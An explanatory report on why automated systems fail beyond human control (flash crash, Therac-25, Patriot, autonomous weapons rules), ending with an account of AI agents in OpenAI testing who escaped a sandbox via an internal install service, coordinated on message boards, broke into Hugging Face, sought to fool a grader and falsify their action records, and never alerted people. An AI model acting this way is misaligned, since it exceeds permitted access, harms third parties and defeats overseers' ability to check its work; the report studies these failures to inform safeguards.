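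Investors were already nervous about the economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. That afternoon an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), put their value at more than $4 billion. The firm was protecting itself against losses elsewhere, not betting on a crash, according to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade.

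The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In a calm market, this is a sensible way to avoid overwhelming buyers. But high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other, because their programs avoid holding much for long. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, so the first program sold faster.

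In a hypothetical example, if investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived. On the actual day, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program's sale, which would normally have taken several hours, was over in 20 minutes.

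The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. At about 2:45 p.m. in New York, the E-mini dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in half a second. Almost half of that drop happened within five milliseconds. By then the falling price was setting off stop orders, standing instructions to sell once the price reaches a certain level, and those sales pushed the price down further.

An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to rise when trading resumed. Five seconds gave people little time to react, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the feedback loop between the programs.

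It didn't protect everyone. Chilton describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets had already spread the shock to other markets. Over the next 15 minutes, some shares sold for as little as one cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 of the strangest trades, but few accidents can be reversed this way.

People still disagree about the cause. CME Group stressed the bad news from Europe and said its own markets had worked properly throughout, as one would expect an exchange to say. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with using a program to manipulate prices. A senior CFTC official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that day. Chilton thought there was "no one culprit", and Scharre reports that independent research also points to several causes. The analyses seem to agree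 that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

In the flash crash, the programs seem to have done roughly what their owners wanted, unlike the broken program that caused Knight Capital's loss two years later. Testing each program separately might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from a loop that ran through several companies' programs, and no company could see the others' code.

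### Could automated forces start a war?

Scharre fears a military version of the flash crash, in which the automated systems of two countries react to each other and turn a minor incident into a battle before any leader can make a decision. Most of the conditions that made the market unstable would be present, since the systems would be fast, each side would keep its software secret, and each would be trying to exploit the other's. After the flash crash, regulators could impose automatic pauses on all traders, but no one can impose them on two enemy countries.

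Imagine two countries whose drones patrol the same strait. One side's drone switches on a targeting radar as a precaution. The other side's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The first side's software has a rule that jamming during a crisis counts as an attack, so it fires. Careful officers could have approved each of these rules.

Restraint on one side may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose country A's drones respond to any attack with 1.3 times as much fire as they received, while country B's respond with only 0.9 times, which should calm things down. A full exchange, with one response from each side, multiplies the firing by 1.3 × 0.9, or 1.17, so after ten exchanges it is almost five times as heavy. If each response takes two seconds, ten exchanges take 40 seconds. If A's factor were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the fighting would slowly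 fade. B can't tell which case it is in, because A keeps its rules secret.

There is little direct evidence for this danger, and there seems to be no documented case of opposing automated forces escalating against each other without people deciding to. The indirect evidence is the analogy with markets and a number of false alarms. In 1979, American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Someone had loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed. The 1983 false alarm that Petrov dismissed was similar. Both cases show that machines can make the first error. But people decided how to respond to each warning, so neither case can show what two automated systems would do to each other.

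The F-16's attack on the Patriot radar is perhaps the closest thing to a real example. The exchange ended there because the radar was destroyed and the people on both sides were allies who could resolve the matter afterwards.

War may be less prone than trading to automated systems setting each other off. Weapons have to travel and they run out, while a program can trade the same contracts thousands of times. Many automated weapons today only shoot down incoming missiles, which gives an opponent little to retaliate against. Commanders also generally don't want their forces to start wars without their approval. The fear is most justified for cyberattacks and jamming, where moves take milliseconds and repeating them takes almost no resources. For ships and aircraft, the risk depends on how freely militaries let machines fire first during a crisis.

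### Organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers think Perrow was too gloomy. They study what they call high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for decades with very few serious accidents. The standard examples are the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, which Hawley also cited.

The disagreement is about who should be in charge when something goes wrong. Perrow thought that tight coupling requires central control, because a small mishap can spread before people have time to confer, but that complex interaction requires decisions by those on the spot, who know how the equipment behaves. An organisation can't easily have both, so Perrow expected accidents whichever it chose. The reliability researchers answer that good organisations switch between the two, following a strict chain of command in routine work and deferring to whoever knows most, whatever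 their rank, when trouble starts. These organisations also study small failures closely and let experienced operators bypass procedures that don't fit the situation.

The Navy's impressive record is evidence against any claim that hazardous systems must fail often, but weaker evidence against the claim that they will fail eventually. An organisation with a 2% chance of disaster each year would have a 36% chance of getting through 50 years without one. The researchers could fairly reply that they also look at how crews handle hundreds of small problems, which is more informative than the absence of disasters.

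Both sides can accept that good organisations have fewer accidents, but they differ about technologies where a single accident would be intolerable. Perrow thought that people have to shut down or radically redesign some of these technologies if they aren't willing to live with the risk.

Scholars have proposed managing autonomous weapons the way high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, manage their operations. This would help with maintenance, training and the decision to launch, but much less during a failure that lasts half a second. A carrier's deck crew can also notice something odd and stop work, whereas a thousand copies of one program will all miss the same problem.

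### Faults that begin before delivery

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both theories start too late, because they look at what militaries do with software once they have it, while many accidents begin years earlier, when officials write the requirements and contractors build the system. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions come at the concept stage.

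Military software has mostly followed a "waterfall" model, in which each stage has to finish before the next begins. The soldiers who will use the system usually try it near the end, when changing the basic design would be slow and expensive. According to Ding, this leads to accidents because the controls may be confusing, the developers may never learn how people use the system, and known problems may remain because it is too late to fix them. Hawley told him that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. Soldiers were given the panel anyway because the Army had already paid for it.

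Ding's clearest example is another Patriot failure. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The software counted time in tenths of a second, and a computer that works in binary can't store one tenth exactly. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After the system had run continuously for 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched for it in the wrong part of the sky.

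Every Patriot with that software drifted at the same rate, and restarting the computer reset the error. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the system running for so long.

Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a fix. That seems right. His claim that a better Army culture could not have prevented it is less convincing. Reliability researchers recommend habits like passing on news of a known fault quickly and asking crews how long they leave their machines on. The contractor would just have had to adopt these habits too.

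He tests the theory on four cases. Three are accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The fourth case is a success. Developers had worked with users to improve, step by step, the software that helped run the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Four cases can show that the mechanism is real, but not how often waterfall projects lead to accidents, because plenty of systems built that way have never had a serious one.

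Ding recommends building software in short cycles and involving operators from the start, though he grants that even operators can't foresee every situation. Short cycles would probably have got the correction to Dhahran sooner. But they also mean sending new code to every unit far more often, so developers have to catch a bad update while it is still on a few machines.

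## Limits that work when no one can intervene

Wiener advised people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose before starting it if they could not correct it in time. Owners are rarely that sure, so they also need limits, set in advance, that reduce the damage when they are wrong. One such limit is trying an update on a few machines before sending it to the rest. Another is a household fuse, which melts when too much current flows, even if no one is home or knows the cause.

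### What a limit can reduce

Before starting a machine, its owners can reduce the harm each action could do and the number of actions the machine can take. They can slow it, restrict what it can reach, cap its actions or its running time, or make the harm easier to reverse.

| Limit | What it reduces | What triggers it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pause | Speed | A large price move in a short time | Traders rush to sell before it starts |
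| Permitted area for a weapon | Reach | The weapon arrives at the boundary | An enemy jams or fakes its position signal |
| Staged release of software | Reach | Every new version | The fault doesn't appear during the trial |
| Cap on a trading firm's position | Number of actions | The position reaches a set size | The cap only sends a warning |
| Small ammunition load | Number of actions | The weapon fires its last round | Commanders launch more weapons |
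| Self-destruct timer | Running time | A set time passes | The timer breaks, or the harm comes sooner |
| Delayed deletion | Permanence | Every deletion | Nobody notices before the delay ends |

The clean-up script that reportedly deleted 48,218 live files shows how much the choice of limit matters. It was supposed to delete about 7,300 files, so a cap of 8,000 deletions would have left room for that job. But the script was also deleting live files, and at its average mix it would still have deleted almost 7,000 of them before reaching the cap. With a speed limit of 10 files a second, it would have run for an hour and a half, and someone who checked after five minutes could have stopped it after about 2,600 live files were gone. If the developer had denied the script permission to change the live folders, it would have deleted no live files.

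Restricting reach worked best here because the developer knew exactly which files the script must not touch. When people don't know this in advance, as often happens, a cruder cap on speed or number is more useful because it requires less foresight.

### The Therac-25

A limit also depends on whatever enforces it. The safety of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, depended largely on the same software that ran the treatment. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died of their injuries.

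The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the usual current at a metal target, and a filter evened out the X-rays before they reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam without the target and filter in place.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to guard against this, as well as mechanical interlocks, which physically block unsafe actions. AECL did not carry all of these protections over to the Therac-25, and left more of the checking to software.

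On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed the mistake and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the change, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in place. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to frequent harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

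The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later estimates were that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same correction at the same keyboard led to a fatal overdose for another patient.

The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. At a teaching clinic in Chicago, students who made similar typing mistakes on the Therac-20 only blew fuses. This is unusually good evidence for interlocks, because the same error did much less harm on the machine that had them. But the interlocks may also have hidden the error. The older software hadn't hurt anyone, which gave AECL a reason to trust it.

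Fixing the error didn't prevent the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, which came from a different one. The software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

AECL then added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner explain that it protects against many hardware and software faults because it responds to the radiation, whatever the cause. Its designers still had to know which level was unsafe. Knowing what is unsafe is harder in software projects where the accident comes from a condition that nobody wrote into the requirements, which Leveson and Turner found to be the more common case.

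Many engineers seem to have learned only part of the lesson. Looking back after 30 years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. A rule in an AI agent's instructions is similarly weak, since some agents have got past such restrictions. Denying an agent the password to the live database is closer to an interlock.

### Trading pauses

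After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators made automatic pauses a standard part of the stock market. For each share, exchanges calculate an average price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it, usually 5% either way for large companies. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause it for five minutes. For most of the day, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% closes it until the next day. The whole market paused four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

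A pause of several minutes gives people time to find out what is happening, but the prospect of one can also make them more eager to sell. China introduced a market-wide pause on 4 January 2016, triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. Prices reached both triggers that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. Some investors probably sold early because they feared a pause would trap them, which pushed prices closer to the trigger. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

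Pauses can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price some of the funds, because the shares those funds held weren't trading.

A firm can also lose a fortune without moving any single price far enough to trigger a trading pause, so it needs limits of its own. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. The account had a $2 million limit, which would have stopped the trading in about a second if it had been enforced automatically. A limit that strict might also have blocked some legitimate trades, but Knight could have tolerated many blocked trades to avoid losing $460 million.

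### Area, time and ammunition

Militaries already restrict most of their autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), they generally use these weapons only against military objects such as missiles and radars, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many are also fixed in place. The US Army's later rule for Patriot similarly allows automatic fire only at certain kinds of target.

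International law has required automatic limits on some weapons for more than a century. A 1907 convention allowed drifting sea mines only if they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control. It also required anchored mines to become harmless if they broke loose.

A 1996 agreement limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can stay live. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month and up to ten after four months. A battery is a good backup because the mine can't explode once the battery is dead. But a timer doesn't protect someone who steps on a mine on the second day, and most governments soon decided to ban anti-personnel mines.

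A limited supply of ammunition is probably the most dependable limit on a weapon, since no software has to enforce it. A drone with two missiles can't fire a third, however badly its computer fails. A boundary on a map is weaker because the drone has to locate itself correctly, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals. Both limits apply to each drone separately, so a flaw that many drones share can still do great harm.

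Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that some autonomous weapons may need to run at human speed so that the user can step in. That speed would make a defence against incoming missiles useless. It would affect a drone that searches for radars for hours much less, because a minute's wait before each attack would rarely matter.

### Releasing software in stages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. Many couldn't restart properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of its customers' machines and waited, closer to 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since begun to release such updates in stages.

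The trial has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a new version gives each delivery robot a 1% chance of failing per day. If the owner tries it on ten robots for a week, the chance that at least one will fail is only about 50%. With 100 robots, at least one failure during the week is almost certain.

Adding robots to a trial doesn't make it more likely to catch a shared flaw that stops every robot on one day in 1,000. A week's trial has a 0.7% chance of catching it. A longer trial has a better chance, but it delays urgent repairs and leaves the robots outside the trial with the old fault for longer.

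### Actions that people can undo

Owners can also let a machine act quickly but delay the part that can't be undone. Many file services move deleted files to a bin and erase them only after a few weeks. Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, now delays deletions too.

This fails when the same command can reach the copies, as happened with PocketOS's backups, or when nobody has checked that the copies work, as at GitLab. It also depends on someone noticing the loss in time, which is less likely for a file that people open once a year. It does not work for a missile, so a weapon needs tighter limits on everything else.

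### Why a stop button may not help

A stop button works only if someone knows to press it, the signal gets through and the machine is safe once it stops. At Tyler, the console gave the operator no reason to stop the treatment. At Knight, staff could see something was wrong but had no rule for when to disconnect. The signal is less reliable in war, because an enemy can jam the link to a weapon.

Designers can guard against a lost signal by building the machine to run only while it receives permission. Some trains, for example, stop unless the driver holds down a pedal or handle. But a broken link then also stops machines that are working properly, as seems to have happened to the robotaxis in Wuhan.

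Stopping can itself be dangerous, most obviously for an aircraft in flight. In traffic, the right response may depend on details that the machine gets wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software was designed to pull over after minor crashes, and it mistook this one for a side collision, so the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. She would have been better off if the car had stayed still, but the stranded passengers in Wuhan needed cars that could pull over.

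The ICRC thinks the user of an autonomous weapon must be able to deactivate it in time. If that is impossible, the weapon should have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup. The ICRC adds that these features alone don't satisfy the legal duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower one could do the job with less harm to civilians, the law may require the commander to use the slower one.

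### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every attack. The 2023 version also calls for realistic testing and for limits set in advance. A weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised defences of bases and ships against fast attacks are exempt.

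The update the president ordered in June was due in early September, so some of these details may be out of date. The Pentagon also plans to use such weapons more widely. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set the deadlines two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

The UN talks are held under a convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide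 whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

Governments agree on more of the content than this outcome suggests. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the expert group, already includes many of the limits described above. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. That wording would allow a weapon that nobody can call back, as long as a timer destroys or disables it. According to a UN transcript, the group later reached consensus on a set of elements without deciding their legal status. Some members interpret even these elements narrowly.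 In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate insists that references to human control do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Requiring a safe state is sensible, but this kind of oversight depends on a person having time to act. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would also probably not count as high-risk.

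Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the EU's member states gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026. The rules for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. One reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), is that the technical standards are late. Only one was out by October 2026, and it covers quality management, so companies still have little official detail on what adequate oversight involves.

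### The dispute over a ban

Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would ban only certain kinds. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that prohibits those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. The treaty would strictly limit other autonomous weapons, so ships could keep their defences against missiles. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people, and counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to one. Before the November conference, the group noted that states could try another procedure if they failed to reach consensus (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

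The legal case for a ban rests on the laws of war, which require people to judge each attack in its circumstances. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly when or where it will strike, or what will set it off. Civilians may walk into the area after the launch. An enemy soldier may surrender, which makes attacking that soldier illegal, but a sensor may not recognise the surrender. The ICRC also argues for acting soon, because bans have worked best when governments agreed on them before anyone used the weapon in battle, as with lasers designed to blind people.

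Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, which machines don't have. A machine also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that breaks the laws of war. He doesn't expect such machines to be perfect, and he has favoured a moratorium until they outperform soldiers. If he is right, more civilians would die under a permanent ban.

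The argument is serious, but it describes what a well-designed machine could do. A commander who doesn't want to lose an expensive drone may not program it to wait. The governor would also depend on the weapon's sensors. If they classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, as Patriot's computers did in 2003, the governor would presumably allow the attack, though Arkin could fairly reply that the human crew allowed it too.

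### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would come from comparing the same weapon with and without human approval, in similar conditions, with independent investigators counting the civilians it harmed. If 2% of attacks with human approval wrongly hit civilians, compared with 1% of attacks without it, researchers would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large war can produce that many, but the militaries would have to share their records, and investigators would have to reach the sites.

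Even with a clear result, testers would know little about rare failures that affect every copy of a weapon at once. To study those failures, they would have to try to deceive the weapons as an enemy would, then count the wrong attacks that follow before the limits on area, time and ammunition take effect.

Commanders may also attack more often if attacks cost less and put none of their own soldiers at risk. If machines halve the civilian harm per attack but commanders order three times as many attacks, total civilian harm rises by half. A fair comparison must therefore cover whole campaigns as well as single strikes.

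No such comparison seems to be public. Arkin's side already has a strong case for missile defences, since there are few civilians in the way and a person would often be too slow. Nobody has shown the same for weapons that search for and attack people in towns, and it seems reasonable to expect proof from those who want to use them. Some opponents would reject these weapons even with that proof, because they think a machine should never select a human being to kill.

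## AI agents that carry on past their limits

An AI agent sometimes looks for a way around its limits. Simpler systems don't, which is partly why limits on them work. When a fuse melts, the current stops, and when a script lacks permission to delete a file, it prints an error message.

On 8 May 2026, during training at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online, which was impossible because it had no internet access. An ordinary program would have reported the missing documents and stopped, but the agent kept working and eventually tried to reach the internet through an internal service that OpenAI provided only for installing software. According to OpenAI, the attempt failed but accidentally left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename];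 upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

AI agents can learn to get around limits without malice or self-awareness. OpenAI trains its models partly by letting them try a task many times and making whatever they did in the successful attempts more likely. If an attempt succeeds by getting around a limit, the training reinforces that too. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent found that its browser had far more power over the computer than necessary, used that power to change the time, and earned the reward. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

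An error becomes an escape when an agent meets a limit and continues past it. The clean-up script that reportedly deleted 48,218 files did its damage because it failed to recognise a boundary, but agents that escape have often described the boundary accurately in their own working notes.

### What OpenAI was testing

In July, OpenAI's agents behaved the same way and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof that it got in. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how people could misuse a model, and therefore which safeguards it needs before release.

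To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that come with its commercial coding product. OpenAI relied instead on an isolated test environment with no direct connection to the internet. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with its safeguards on.

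The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often released products behave like this. In early experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its product's instructions and software cut the tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99%. That is encouraging for customers, but less so for AI companies, which test their strongest models with the safeguards off.

### From notes to an intrusion

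OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July and intended each to work alone. The next day, agents with impossible tasks noticed traces of one another on the service for installing software and began to exchange messages. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the records with OpenAI's permission and gives the fullest account of what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

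By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents handed out work to hundreds of others. They developed rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold or vetoing it, though one agent allowed only 40 seconds for vetoes and then went ahead.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems, and about 700 eventually joined in. They ran their own commands, gained administrator-level access to some systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, roughly one every 20 seconds. The harm was fairly limited. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)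 reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models.

### What the agents were after

The agents hardly needed Hugging Face, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's grading program would have accepted this text. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check how they had obtained the text, so they didn't submit it. Instead, they looked for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI had never installed, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked.

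OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. But METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classed about 60 as mainly interested in the grader and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. It considers the line between these motives blurry.

Words such as "interested" summarise text that the models generated while working. That text is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's apology, which the agent wrote only after the deletion, but a model's written reasoning may still leave out some causes of its behaviour.

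The text makes it hard to argue that the agents had simply misunderstood their instructions. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He is right that the agents never adopted a new purpose of their own. But unlike Wiener's bottle factory, they did not obey their instructions literally, because the tasks told them to use only one particular weakness.

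Agents did occasionally keep to an ethical limit. One judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. A fellow agent vetoed the email as manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea, although both were using access they had no right to.

No agent alerted a person. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent wrote "We can notify? No user." and took the idea no further. About a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their own actions, and in around 7% of the transcripts agents tested this on a small scale and succeeded. Their stated aim was nearly always to fool the automatic grader, and METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people.

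The agents also showed little sign of trying to keep themselves running. Several agreed to experiments that they expected to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. This behaviour is unlike that of Skynet, the machine in the Terminator films that fights back when people try to switch it off.

### Eight weeks of signals

The intrusion was fast, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before it. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the early message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

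On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Investigators then found that agents had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weakness, installed a fresh copy and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. New agents built another board within about a day.

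The attack on Hugging Face began to subside before anyone at OpenAI knew of it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, and the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how its engineers used an open-source model to investigate.

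Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company went to the police and, on 16 July, published a notice. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had already taken over parts of the company's research systems. Some were using access material that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, exchanged information with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. The staff stopped the ExploitGym tests that day, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model.

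People took almost eight weeks from the first sign to make an effective correction, but very little of that time was spent stopping the agents once people understood what the agents were doing. For most of those weeks, people failed to constrain the agents but could still have stopped them. In this respect the case is more like Knight Capital, where staff had the warnings and the means to disconnect, than Schiaparelli, where nobody could have helped.

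### What the investigators could not see

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company had agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and fixes were effective. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

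The investigators could not question or rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. They also had no time to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the intrusion. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

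METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since they come from records that the investigators could cross-check. The claims about motives depend much more on the AI readers.

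### A formula for escape

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a model of why impossible tasks are so risky. An agent makes up to K attempts at a task. On each attempt, it may complete the task (with chance s), stop safely by giving up or asking a person (with chance g), or escape (with chance e), meaning that it does something outside its limits and the action takes effect. Otherwise it tries again.

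Suppose these chances stay the same throughout, and let h = s + g + e, the chance that any one attempt ends the run. The agent gets as far as attempt number t only if none of the earlier attempts ended it, which has a probability of (1 − h)^(t − 1). It then escapes with chance e. Adding this up over all K attempts gives

chance of escape = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The bracketed term is the chance that the run ends before the budget runs out, and e/h is the share of those endings that are escapes. In the table, e is 0.01 in every row except the third.

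| Situation | s | g | e | Escape within 50 attempts | Escape within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task, agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 39% | 99% |
| Impossible task, agent sometimes stops | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 18% | 20% |
| Impossible task, agent never stops, barrier fails half as often | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 22% | 92% |
| Possible task, agent never gives up | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 5% | 5% |

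The agents in the first and last rows are equally likely to escape on any given attempt. The agent with the possible task usually finishes before it escapes, while the other keeps trying. An agent that never stops attempting an impossible task will eventually escape, however small e is. A modest tendency to give up keeps the chance of escape at 20%, even over unlimited attempts.

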